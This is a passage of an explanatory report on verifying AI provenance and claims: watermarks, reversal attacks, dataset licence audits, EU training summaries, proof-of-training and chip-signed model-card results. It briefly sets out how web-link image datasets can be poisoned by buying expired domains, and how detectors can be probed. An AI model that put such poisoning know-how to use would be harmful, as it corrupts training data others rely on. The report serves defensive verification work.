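Microsoft helped found C2PA, but in its report, Young and colleagues acknowledge that the available methods provide little certainty. They considered a company that combines a manifest, a watermark, and a fingerprint of the picture's appearance stored in a database. Each check can succeed, fail or return an intermediate result. For media created and signed on a secure online service, they listed 60 possible combinations of results, of which only 20 gave high confidence.

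Those 20 combinations fall into two groups. In the first, the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash. In the second, the file's watermark contains a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest, and the hash in that copy matches the file. In both, the checker can be confident that the file is exactly what the signer signed. Microsoft would vouch for the truth of the signer's statements only if it had generated and signed the media itself.

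Both situations require an exact copy. If someone crops the picture, the watermark may survive, but the hash will no longer match. Young and colleagues advise showing such uncertain results only to forensic investigators, because the general public might trust them too much. That restriction removes much of the reason for adding a watermark, since its advantage over metadata is that it can survive cropping. For pictures and sound that may reach the public, the EU code instead requires signatories to offer the public a detector for each kind of mark they use.

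Microsoft's caution makes more sense given what the report calls reversal attacks, which make real media look artificial or artificial media look real. Suppose an official wants to discredit a genuine photograph of police beating a protester. He opens it in an AI editing tool and changes an insignificant patch of pavement. The tool correctly records that AI has modified the picture and adds its watermark. Although every record is accurate, a platform that checks only the watermark then labels the photograph as AI-generated, and the official can dismiss the beating as an invention.

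A stricter threshold can't prevent this, because the watermark is genuine. Young and colleagues propose instead showing viewers a small copy of the original picture and the area that changed, so they can judge whether the edit matters. This requires a detailed manifest and a platform that preserves it.

The law leaves some doubt about which edits need a mark. Article 50 exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the original. DLA Piper gives the examples of removing a blemish, adjusting colours and increasing resolution, and notes that the code does not say precisely when such edits become manipulation. One editing tool could therefore reasonably mark an edited photograph that another would leave unmarked.

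### The costs of checking the content itself

Reading a watermark is a content check because the detector examines the pixels or words themselves. Anthropic reports that its text watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds nothing to the price. But the check works only if the company behind the generator cooperates.

Watermark detection also depends on secrecy. Someone with unlimited access to a detector can learn from its results how the watermark works, so Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before a company opens one to the public. The EU code lets providers restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, partly because the results are less reliable. An outsider who uses a company's online detector can't repeat the test independently, so she has to rely on the word of the company that made the content. The code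 does require the company to give her, on request, a signed copy of the result with a hash of the file she submitted.

A reporter checking a leaked recording also has to upload it, and she may not want to send it to an AI company, even though the code requires providers to delete uploads immediately after the check. She may have to upload it several times, because a checker currently has to try each provider's system in turn (IPTC, 2026). Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for example with a shared detector or a readable marker in the file that shows which detector to use. Detection is generally free, but providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee, unless they are journalists, researchers or regulators.

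A *forensic detector* looks for unintended traces that AI models leave, such as unnatural textures, so it can work even if the generator adds no label or watermark. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors might reach about 95 per cent accuracy on pictures from known generators, provided nobody has tried to fool the detectors. Research they cite found that off-the-shelf detectors did much worse on difficult tests.

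Even 95 per cent accuracy would be too low for routine use. If a newspaper checked 10,000 pictures and 100 were AI-generated, the detector would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 real ones. About five out of six flagged pictures would be genuine. Bontcheva and colleagues judged forensic detection too immature to meet the Act's requirements and made it optional. Young and colleagues warn that people will be more inclined to believe a better detector's mistakes.

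Forensic detectors are nevertheless the main defence against openly released models, because anyone can download these models and run them without adding marks. A watermark trained into the model itself would be harder to avoid, but the code only encourages developers to provide model-level marking. WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on openly released models in its comments on the second draft. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the final version softened the rules on model-level marking.

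Under California's law, from January 2027, websites that distribute models may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't put durable marks in its output. The rule doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

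## Licence tags on training datasets

Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, also hosts many of the datasets that developers train them on. Uploaders can name a licence in a dataset's description, and the site shows it as a tag, such as "MIT" or "Apache-2.0". Both are *permissive* licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the material as long as copies keep the licence text and copyright notice.

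Suppose a student copies 50,000 film reviews from newspaper websites, uploads them and chooses the MIT tag. A company looking for training data might take the tag to mean any of three things:

1. The uploader chose "MIT".
2. The dataset comes with the text of the MIT licence and a notice naming the copyright owner.
3. The uploader had the right to license the reviews.

The tag establishes only the first, and anyone can check the second by opening the files. The third depends on the newspapers and their reviewers, who do not know of the student.

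### Comparing tags with the creators' own terms

In the first large audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model, for example, to follow instructions. For each dataset, annotators searched its research paper, code and web pages for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself. They then compared that licence with the one shown on Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and the catalogue Papers with Code.

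Each site listed no licence for about 70 per cent of the datasets. The annotators' search reduced that share to about 30 per cent. The paper also reports error rates above 50 per cent, but these count missing licences as errors. Hugging Face's licence listings differed from the annotators' for roughly 65 per cent of the datasets, and in about three-quarters of those cases Hugging Face listed no licence but the annotators had found one.

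A wrong tag can do more harm than a missing one, because people act on it. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, but the annotators agreed with that tag for only 176. The creators had limited another 122 to non-commercial or academic use, and the annotators found no licence for the data in the remaining 164. Mahari and colleagues suggest that contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

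Some of these disagreements depend on the annotators' debatable choice to count OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. The terms forbid customers to build competing models from OpenAI's output, but they may not bind people who merely download the resulting dataset. The audit also accepted the creators' own statements, so if the student with the film reviews had written "MIT" in a research paper as well as on Hugging Face, the annotators would have recorded a match.

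### Permissive tags without the licence

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined the tag's second meaning, whether the paperwork is there. They started with the descriptions of all 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those that at least one user had "liked", along with the models those were built on. They traced each model back to the datasets its developer had declared and forward to GitHub applications whose code loads it. This produced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application.

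In 28,724 of the chains, all three items had a permissive licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). A program called ScanCode then searched their files for a copyright notice and for text that matched the licence by at least 90 per cent.

| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with a permissive licence | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Full licence text present | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
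| Copyright notice present | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both present | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

96.5 per cent of the permissively tagged datasets lacked the licence text. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, seven had both the licence text and a notice.

Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they aren't lawyers, argue that without these documents the permission becomes legally ambiguous, and ordinary copyright, which reserves all rights to the owner, may apply instead. The practical risk surely varies. Anthropic published its dataset hh-rlhf under an MIT tag without the full licence text, but it made the dataset itself and evidently meant people to use it. The student's film reviews would be much riskier to use, even with perfect paperwork.

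Much of the gap between the two sites probably comes from their design. GitHub projects conventionally keep a separate licence file, whereas Hugging Face treats the licence as a line of metadata. Hugging Face could add the standard licence text automatically whenever an uploader picks a tag, which would greatly improve the audit's figures but provide no new information about who owns the data.

The researchers also tested whether models kept the notices of their datasets and whether applications kept the notices of their models, starting only from datasets and models with complete paperwork. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 links (28 per cent), and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 (6 per cent). Fewer licences were probably broken than the second figure suggests, because the duty to keep a notice applies to copies, and an application may contain only a line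 of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs.

### From 21 datasets to 1,656 applications

The popular model MiniLM (in full, all-MiniLM-L6-v2) shows how little a licence tag can reveal about what lies behind it. The model is tagged Apache-2.0 and turns sentences into lists of numbers, so that a program can search for text with a similar meaning. In a July follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 1,656 GitHub applications that use it.

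MiniLM has an Apache-2.0 tag, but its files don't include the full licence text, so a developer who wants to add the model to a commercial search tool has none to pass on. The tag also doesn't show the licence terms of the 21 datasets listed in the model's description. Nine of them declare no licence, and three have *share-alike* terms, which require anyone who adapts the material to release the result under the same conditions.

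It is harder to say whether the tag is wrong. Jewitt and colleagues treat a dataset without a licence as all rights reserved. Mahari and colleagues argue that developers can often treat such a dataset as commercially usable because its creators imposed no conditions, though this depends on the country and on how much risk the developer accepts. Share-alike terms raise another difficulty because it is legally unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data.

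The July study found the same pattern in 232,270 chains. In 62.3 per cent of them, at least one item had no declared licence. In the rest, permissive terms on a dataset reappeared on the application in 95.1 per cent of cases, but share-alike terms did so in only 4.7 per cent. The paper calls this "license laundering". Because it compares tags rather than legal rights, it measures how often conditions disappear from the tags, and some of those conditions may never have bound the application.

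Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a false MIT licence tag until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. The books' owners had given no one permission.

### The price of looking further

Scanning files for licence texts takes few resources. Jewitt and colleagues scanned 38,518 datasets, models and applications, and saved computation by downloading only files with likely names, such as "LICENSE" or "README". Compared with complete scans of 1,089 projects, this shortcut missed the licences entirely in 6.4 per cent of the projects, and in only 1.4 per cent of the datasets. A website could run the same scan on every upload, but this would check only the licence paperwork.

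Tracing a dataset to its sources takes skilled labour, or a program that can do some of the work. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) at LG's research arm describe such a program in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*. It starts at a dataset's web page, looks for the licence and the list of sources, and repeats the search for each source until it finds no more. The researchers compared it with lawyers on 216 popular datasets, scoring both against answers that five legal experts had agreed on.

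| | Lawyer | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Time per dataset | 40 minutes | 53 seconds |
| Cost per dataset | $207 | $0.29 |
| Accuracy in finding sources | 64% | 81% |
| Accuracy in finding licence terms | 88% | 96% |

At these rates, checking 1,000 datasets would cost $207,000 with lawyers and $290 with the program. The 29 cents per dataset covers only computer rental, not developing the program or having a person review its answers. The comparison is from early 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

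Tracing a dataset's sources can change its risk rating. UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers with ratings, has an MIT licence tag, and Kim and colleagues rated it low-risk when they considered it alone. Its sources include output from OpenAI's GPT-4 and, further back, text from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. When they included these sources, they put UltraFeedback in the highest risk class. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences allowed commercial use, only 605 (21 per cent) still looked acceptable after tracing.

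That result depends on a strict scoring rule. The program gives each source a mark from 1 to 5 on 14 criteria, such as the right to modify the data. It then gives the whole dataset the worst mark that any source received on each criterion. One web-scraped source can therefore give a large collection poor marks, although a court might well find the use lawful. Tracing also still relies on declarations, though older ones. Kim and colleagues found licence terms for 8,072 of the 17,429 datasets, tools and other sources they examined. For most of the rest, no terms seemed to be available online.

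Establishing who holds the rights is the most expensive step and often gives no firm answer. Mahari and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading test for AI models. Its makers took passages from 539 Wikipedia articles and paid workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. A lawyer would have to consider the Wikipedia authors' rights, the status of the new questions, and perhaps a separate EU right in the collection as a whole. US law may excuse the copying as fair use, while the EU has a narrower exception for data mining.

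Courts are still working out the basic rules. In the US case Bartz v. Anthropic, a judge held that training on the books at issue was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Jewitt and colleagues report that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The outcome depended on how the company had obtained its copies, which a licence tag has no field to record. In Europe, the first generative AI copyright case to reach the EU's highest court had reached only the stage of an adviser's opinion on 3 November 2026, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

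Still, a modest amount of legal research could clarify the licensing of many models. Jewitt and colleagues found that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had been trained on data without one. Widely used collections such as ImageNet-1K, The Pile and BookCorpus affect thousands of applications. Someone could investigate the most heavily used datasets properly and publish the results, so that each developer doesn't have to repeat the work.

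### The EU's summary of training content

All of this depends on developers declaring what they trained on, but only 7.1 per cent of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face listed any training dataset. The EU's AI Act now requires a public summary of the training content for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name large public datasets and describe their other sources, including scraped websites, user data and text from other AI models. For scraped material, they must list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5 per cent or the top 1,000 domains. Developers may withhold the exact mix of sources, and the name of a private third-party dataset unless its existence is publicly known.

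A local newspaper might therefore not appear even in a complete and honest summary. Fernhill, the invented company with 40,000 pirated novels in its training text, could perhaps hide them behind a vague sentence about third-party data. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, may check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but the notice rules out checking "whether specific content has been used or not". The maximum fine is the same as for failing to mark AI-generated content.

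Compliance grew as enforcement approached and continued to grow afterwards. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five summaries after an exhaustive search in January. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, reported 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. By early December, AIAL's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none that the group could find, such as Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

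The summaries often contain little that an outsider could test. In August, AIAL found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form includes a request for domains. Most mentioned Common Crawl without saying which of its dated editions they had used, so a publisher couldn't check whether its pages were included. On AIAL's scale from A+ to F, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+. Two models from the French company Pleias received A+ for both. These grades measure how much information a summary gives, so a detailed but false summary could score well.

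The Commission has stronger tools. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a channel for whistleblowers. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, says the office is investigating the summaries. The whistleblower channel may matter most for hidden data like Fernhill's novels.

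### Datasets made of web links

Even an accurate declaration can name a dataset whose contents have changed. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, lists more than five billion addresses. LAION put a permissive Creative Commons licence on the list and stated that the pictures remained under their own copyright. The licence was accurate, but developers could not learn from it what was in the pictures.

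In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel narrowed the search using LAION's own scores for unsafe content, then compared fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known illegal images. He found more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed over 1,000. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a version without 2,236 suspect links.

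This check examined the contents of an enormous collection without anyone having to look at billions of pictures. It worked because child-protection organisations already kept lists of fingerprints of known images. The method finds those images and close copies, but it can miss new material. No comparable list covers every copyrighted photograph and the permissions its owner has granted.

Links also allow outsiders to tamper with the data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that anyone can buy an expired domain and put new pictures at the old addresses. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 pictures, or 0.01 per cent, of LAION-400M, an earlier list of 400 million pictures. Developers who later downloaded the pictures would get any replacements under the original captions.

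They propose publishing a hash of each picture along with its link, so that a developer can discard any download that doesn't match. Hashing takes very little computation, but the check also rejects pictures with harmless changes such as recompression. A match shows only that a picture hasn't changed since it was hashed, so the illegal pictures would have passed even if LAION had published hashes in 2022.

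### Looking for traces in the finished model

Someone without access to the training data can sometimes test the model instead. Language models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than new text. A *membership test* measures how well the model predicts a passage and classifies the passage as training data if the prediction is good enough.

Tests that try to detect whether a passage was in a model's training data have worked badly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues tried several such tests on models whose training data is public. In most settings, the tests barely beat guessing. A test no better than guessing that wrongly flags 1 per cent of passages outside the training data will correctly flag only about 1 per cent of those in it. Detection is difficult because large models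 are usually trained on each passage only once or a few times, which leaves a faint trace, and because much new text resembles the training text.

Some tests had looked better because researchers compared older articles, which the model had seen, with articles published after its training. A test could tell the two groups apart by date and topic without detecting any training. Jie Zhang and colleagues make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To know the rate of false accusations, a tester would need to know how the same model would behave if it hadn't trained on the passage, and no such model exists.

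Publishers can get around this by preparing before publication. Suppose a newspaper writes 100 random strings of letters, picks one at random and hides it in an article before publishing it. Later it measures how well a model predicts all 100. If the model never trained on the article, the hidden string has a 1 in 100 chance of being the one it predicts best. If the newspaper does this independently in three articles and the model predicts the hidden string best each time, the chance of coincidence is one in a million. The method doesn't help with books already in circulation, and a developer who filters out odd strings can defeat it.

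A model that reproduces several pages of a novel word for word has almost certainly trained on that text. But the passage could have come from a purchased copy, a pirated one or a long quotation on another website, and after Bartz v. Anthropic, the source could decide a case.

### Proving which data went into training

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a more ambitious check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). In what they call *proof-of-training-data*, the developer gives a checker enough evidence to connect a finished model to a particular dataset. In outline, it works like this:

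1. Before training, the developer commits to the random numbers that will set the model's starting state and the order of the data, so that it can't choose convenient ones later.
2. During training, it saves copies of the unfinished model, known as *checkpoints*.
3. Afterwards, it gives the checker the data in order, the training program and the checkpoints.
4. The checker tests how well each checkpoint predicts the data that supposedly came just before it. Models briefly remember recent data especially well, so text that the developer never used will stand out.
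5. The checker reruns selected parts of the training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The fourth step works where ordinary membership tests fail because the checker can examine the model soon after it was trained on each passage, before the passage's effect on the model fades. In experiments on small language models, including GPT-2, the method detected a wide range of attempted deceptions.

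The method is better at catching data that a developer declared but didn't use than data it used but didn't declare. If Fernhill gives the checker its licensed text and omits the novels, all the declared text may pass the memory test. To detect the omission, the checker would have to rerun a part of the training that included the novels and notice that the result differed. A small difference is hard to interpret because different chips round numbers differently, so even an honest rerun may not match exactly.

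Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh addressed the rounding problem in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). In their scheme, the developer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results and records which rounding decisions were close so that the checker can copy them. Their results matched exactly across three types of NVIDIA chip, for both an image model and GPT-2. With exact matching, a checker would detect even one undeclared novel if they reran the part of training that used it.

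Both methods require the developer to hand over its data and checkpoints, which are among its most valuable secrets. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by letting the developer prove mathematically that it followed a stated training procedure on a fixed dataset, without revealing the data or the model. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Checking a proof took a fraction of a second, but producing one took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years of computation. The checker would then know that the model came from a particular set of files, but would still have to find out who owned them.

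## Model cards, and hardware that signs their claims

A developer that names its training data usually does so in its model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that developers, users and policymakers could compare models on fairness as well as ordinary performance. As *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts, their paper included two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

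The proposed card has nine sections, which, according to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), include basic facts about the model, its intended use, its training and test data, its measured results, ethical questions, and advice to users. The developer writes all nine, and only some contain claims that a computer could test. Someone with the model and the test data can check a test score by recomputing it, whereas a statement about intended use is closer to advice.

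Developers of the most capable models now publish longer documents called system cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns them into trading cards, lists OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. In 2022, the average model card on Hugging Face had 191 words.

### Counting the filled-in sections

That average comes from *What's documented in AI?*, a survey by Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024). Only 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 (43 per cent) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers also measured how often developers had filled in each section of the card.

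| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A program found the sections by searching for keywords, so a mention of CO2 counted as a section on environmental impact. This was a sensible way to read 32,000 model cards, and it answered the researchers' question of what developers document. But if one card gave a model's accuracy as 91 per cent and another gave 61 per cent for the same model and test, the program would have counted both evaluation sections as filled in.

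Automatic tools apparently wrote 542 of the 639 environmental sections. These may be the most accurate sections, since the tools themselves track emissions, but a fill rate counts a measured figure and a guess the same.

The researchers also tested whether cards affect what people download. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately over the next three weeks, relative to 92 similar models. If a card attracts users, developers have a reason to make it impressive, whether or not it is accurate.

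*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked for more detail than earlier audits, grading 100 Hugging Face model cards on how fully they covered each topic. More than 90 per cent included evaluation metrics, but only about 20 per cent covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a model produces its answers.

The most demanding of these audits covers companies instead of individual cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about their main models, with one point for each sufficient disclosure. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stricter questions may explain part of the fall, because 55 of the 100 were new and only nine were unchanged. Of the companies contacted, 30 per cent agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier,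 according to the project's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

Two researchers separately judged whether each answer disclosed enough, and they agreed 89 per cent of the time. IBM, for example, earned the point for cost by estimating that its Granite 3 8B model had cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. A scorer can award that point without seeing IBM's accounts. For some questions, a company could also earn the point by stating that it didn't have the information and naming the supplier that did, such as a cloud provider that knew how much energy the training had used.

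Companies get credit on a few of the questions for making a content check possible. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. On another question, no company adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data. This matters because a model trained on the answers can score well by reproducing them.

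The index took the team a year to produce, so reading declarations can take a lot of work. Repeating the tests for all 13 companies would have been a separate project, and for most of the models it would have required materials that the companies hadn't released.

### What a signed model file proves

A developer can sign the card and the model together, as the invented company Fernhill did with its language model Wren. The signature shows who released the files and that nobody has altered them since.

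Fernhill's software computes the signature from the bytes of the files without running the model, so the signature contains no information about how Wren behaves. A model that gives dangerous medical advice can have a valid signature, and so can one with a flaw the developer hid on purpose.

### Running the test again

If anyone can download a model, the obvious way to check its score is to repeat the test, which can be quick. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released language model, through MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, in about eight minutes on one NVIDIA H100 chip. A translation test took two hours.

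Outsiders often lack the model or the test data, because a company may keep its model secret and a hospital can't publish the patient records it uses for testing. The developer can then give the materials to a third party. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a service at Hugging Face, which can compute certain scores for a developer's model and sign the results. This is a content check, but Hugging Face has to receive the model and can vouch only for what it computes. It can't confirm how the developer trained the model, or describe training data that the developer refuses to hand over.

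### How a chip signs a report

Another possibility is for the developer to run the test on its own machine, inside a part of the processor that it can't tamper with. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Through *remote attestation*, the processor can show someone elsewhere which program is running in that area:

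1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor, where ordinary software can't read it. The manufacturer also certifies the key that will sign the reports.
2. When the protected area starts, the processor computes a hash of the program loaded into it. Engineers call this hash a *measurement*.
3. If the report has to be recent, the person requesting it sends a random number to include, so that the owner can't reuse an old report.
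4. The program does its work and passes a hash of its results to the processor. The processor's protected components sign a report containing the measurement, the random number and the hash of the results.
5. The checker verifies the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurement with the expected value. She can get that value by hashing a published copy of the program herself, or from someone she trusts.

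Suppose Fernhill alters the test program to add ten points to every score. The processor will run the altered program and sign its report, but the program's measurement won't match the expected value, so the checker will reject the result.

The report can cover anything the program calculates. Researchers have proposed using similar reports to show where a chip is or how much training it has done.

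### One entry: "accuracy 91% on test set T"

Duddu and colleagues used this procedure to turn entries in model cards into signed results. In a made-up example, Fernhill also sells Finch, a model that classifies chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. Its card gives an accuracy of 91 per cent on T, a set of 10,000 X-rays that radiologists have labelled. To produce a signed version of this entry, Fernhill would go through these steps:

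1. Fernhill loads the measuring program into the protected area, and the processor hashes it.
2. The program reads the Finch model file and hashes it as it loads. The result is h(M).
3. It reads the 10,000 X-rays and their labels, and computes h(T) in the same way.
4. It runs Finch on each X-ray and compares the answer with the label. Finch is right 9,100 times, so its accuracy is 9,100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.91.
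5. It puts together a short record containing the type of claim ("accuracy"), h(M), h(T) and 0.91. The processor signs a hash of the record along with the measurement of the program.
6. Fernhill adds the record and signature to the card.

A hospital that buys Finch can now check the entry without seeing any X-rays. It verifies the chip's signature and confirms that the measurement belongs to an approved measuring program. It hashes its own copy of Finch and compares the result with h(M). Then it compares h(T) with the hash published by the organisation that assembled the test set.

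Each comparison rules out a particular deception. If Fernhill had tested a larger model than the one it sells, h(M) would not match the hospital's copy. If it had removed the 500 hardest X-rays, h(T) would be wrong. The person who types the card can't change 0.91 to 0.95 without invalidating the signature.

The accuracy figure now comes from a content check, because a program calculated it by examining the model. The hospital reads only a label, but the label preserves the result of that check, as a nuclear inspector's seal does.

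### Results for small models

Laminator, a system by Duddu and colleagues, runs on Intel processors and can sign several kinds of claim. For training data, it can report the distribution of an attribute, such as the ratio of men to women. For a model, it can confirm which data and settings produced it, and report its accuracy, its fairness between groups and its resistance to inputs altered to fool it. It can also confirm that a particular model gave a certain answer to a given input. The signed records use the same format as Hugging Face's card metadata, so the checker's software can assemble a model card from them.

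The researchers tested the system on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. They trained a smaller and a larger model on each dataset, with between 12,000 and 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and measured how much time the hashing and signing added.

| Signed claim | Added time |
|---|---|
| Distribution of an attribute in the data | 0.4% to 2.1% |
| How the model was trained | At most 0.32% |
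| Accuracy | At most 0.35% |
| One answer to one input | 40% to 3,955% |

The percentage in the last row is high because the smallest census model needed less than a millisecond per answer, while the chip took about 29 milliseconds to sign. A faster method is for the protected program to create its own signing key, have the chip certify that key once, and sign each answer with it. This reduced the added time to between 17 and 117 per cent.

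All these figures compare one protected computation with another, so they leave out the overhead of moving the work into the protected area, which could be large. For the larger film-review model, the signature added about an eighth of a second, but training took more than 59 hours, even though the model had only two million parameters. The Intel processor had no graphics chip to speed up the training.

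### Extending the method to language models

Language models need graphics chips, and their training data may not fit into protected memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues, a group that includes three of the four people behind Laminator, built PAL\*M to address both problems. It runs in a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete operating system inside an Intel processor's protected area, and uses an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, which has its own protected mode. The two chips set up an encrypted connection, and the final report includes evidence from both.

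If a large dataset stays on an ordinary disk, Fernhill could cheat by presenting clean data while the program computes the hash, then swapping in other data before training starts. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time.

The researchers solve this with a hash that doesn't depend on order. In simplified form, the program turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers. If three records become 5, 7 and 11, the product is 385 in any order, but replacing a record almost certainly changes it. The real system keeps only the remainder after dividing by a 2,048-bit prime number. It also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so that the machine's owner can't supply record 7 when the program requests record 12.

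PAL\*M covers eight kinds of claim. Three are about datasets: how the data was processed, how an attribute is distributed in it, and whether two different hashes belong to the same dataset. Three more are about the model's original training, later changes such as fine-tuning or compression, and test scores. The last two link a model to a single answer or to an answer within a longer conversation.

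The training experiment used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. The fine-tuning and testing experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and two models about half its size. The table gives the share of total running time spent on hashing and signing.

| Signed claim | Data in protected memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of an attribute (BookCorpus) | 0.02% | 42.5% |
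| Data processing (1 per cent of BookCorpus) | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Training (GPT-2) | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1% to 0.2% | 1.4% to 2.3% |
| MMLU score | 0.9% to 2.5% | 7.7% to 11.2% |

The right-hand column varies so much because hashing a record from disk took about 2.4 milliseconds, whatever the task. Fine-tuning takes hundreds of milliseconds per record, so hashing adds little to it, but it greatly slows a program that only counts words. Finding the distribution of an attribute across BookCorpus took almost ten hours with the data on disk, about four hours longer than without hashing. The developer has to do this only once per dataset.

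With Llama-3.1-8B and the exam questions in protected memory, a signed MMLU score took only 12 seconds longer than an unsigned one. Signing a single answer increased the time from 14.5 seconds to 43.3, mostly because the program had to hash the whole 15-gigabyte model. In a session of 50 questions, the program hashed the model only once, so signing added about 0.6 seconds per question.

Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead as below 11 per cent for common operations. This slightly understates their results, which were 11.2 per cent for the MMLU test and 11.4 per cent for the question session. As with Laminator, the overhead is measured against the same work already running in protected mode.

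The experiments are more encouraging for signing test scores than for signing records of training. The prototype assumes that the model fits in the memory of one graphics chip, and the researchers leave training across many machines to future work. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips, so nobody can yet use PAL\*M to sign a record of how one of those models was trained.

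If the method worked at that scale, it would address a weakness in partial reruns of training, which can miss data the developer didn't declare. The protected program hashes every record it uses, so Fernhill couldn't train Wren on pirated novels and report the hash of a dataset without them. But a hash doesn't reveal what is in the data. Someone would still have to examine the dataset that matches the hash, or write a measuring program that searches it for known pirated books.

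### What the hospital still has to trust

The hospital has replaced much of its trust in Fernhill with trust in the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who extracts a signing key from a processor can sign any accuracy figure. Duddu and colleagues leave it to the manufacturers to prevent such leaks. With PAL\*M, the hospital has to rely on both Intel and NVIDIA. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this dependence, but they are far slower.

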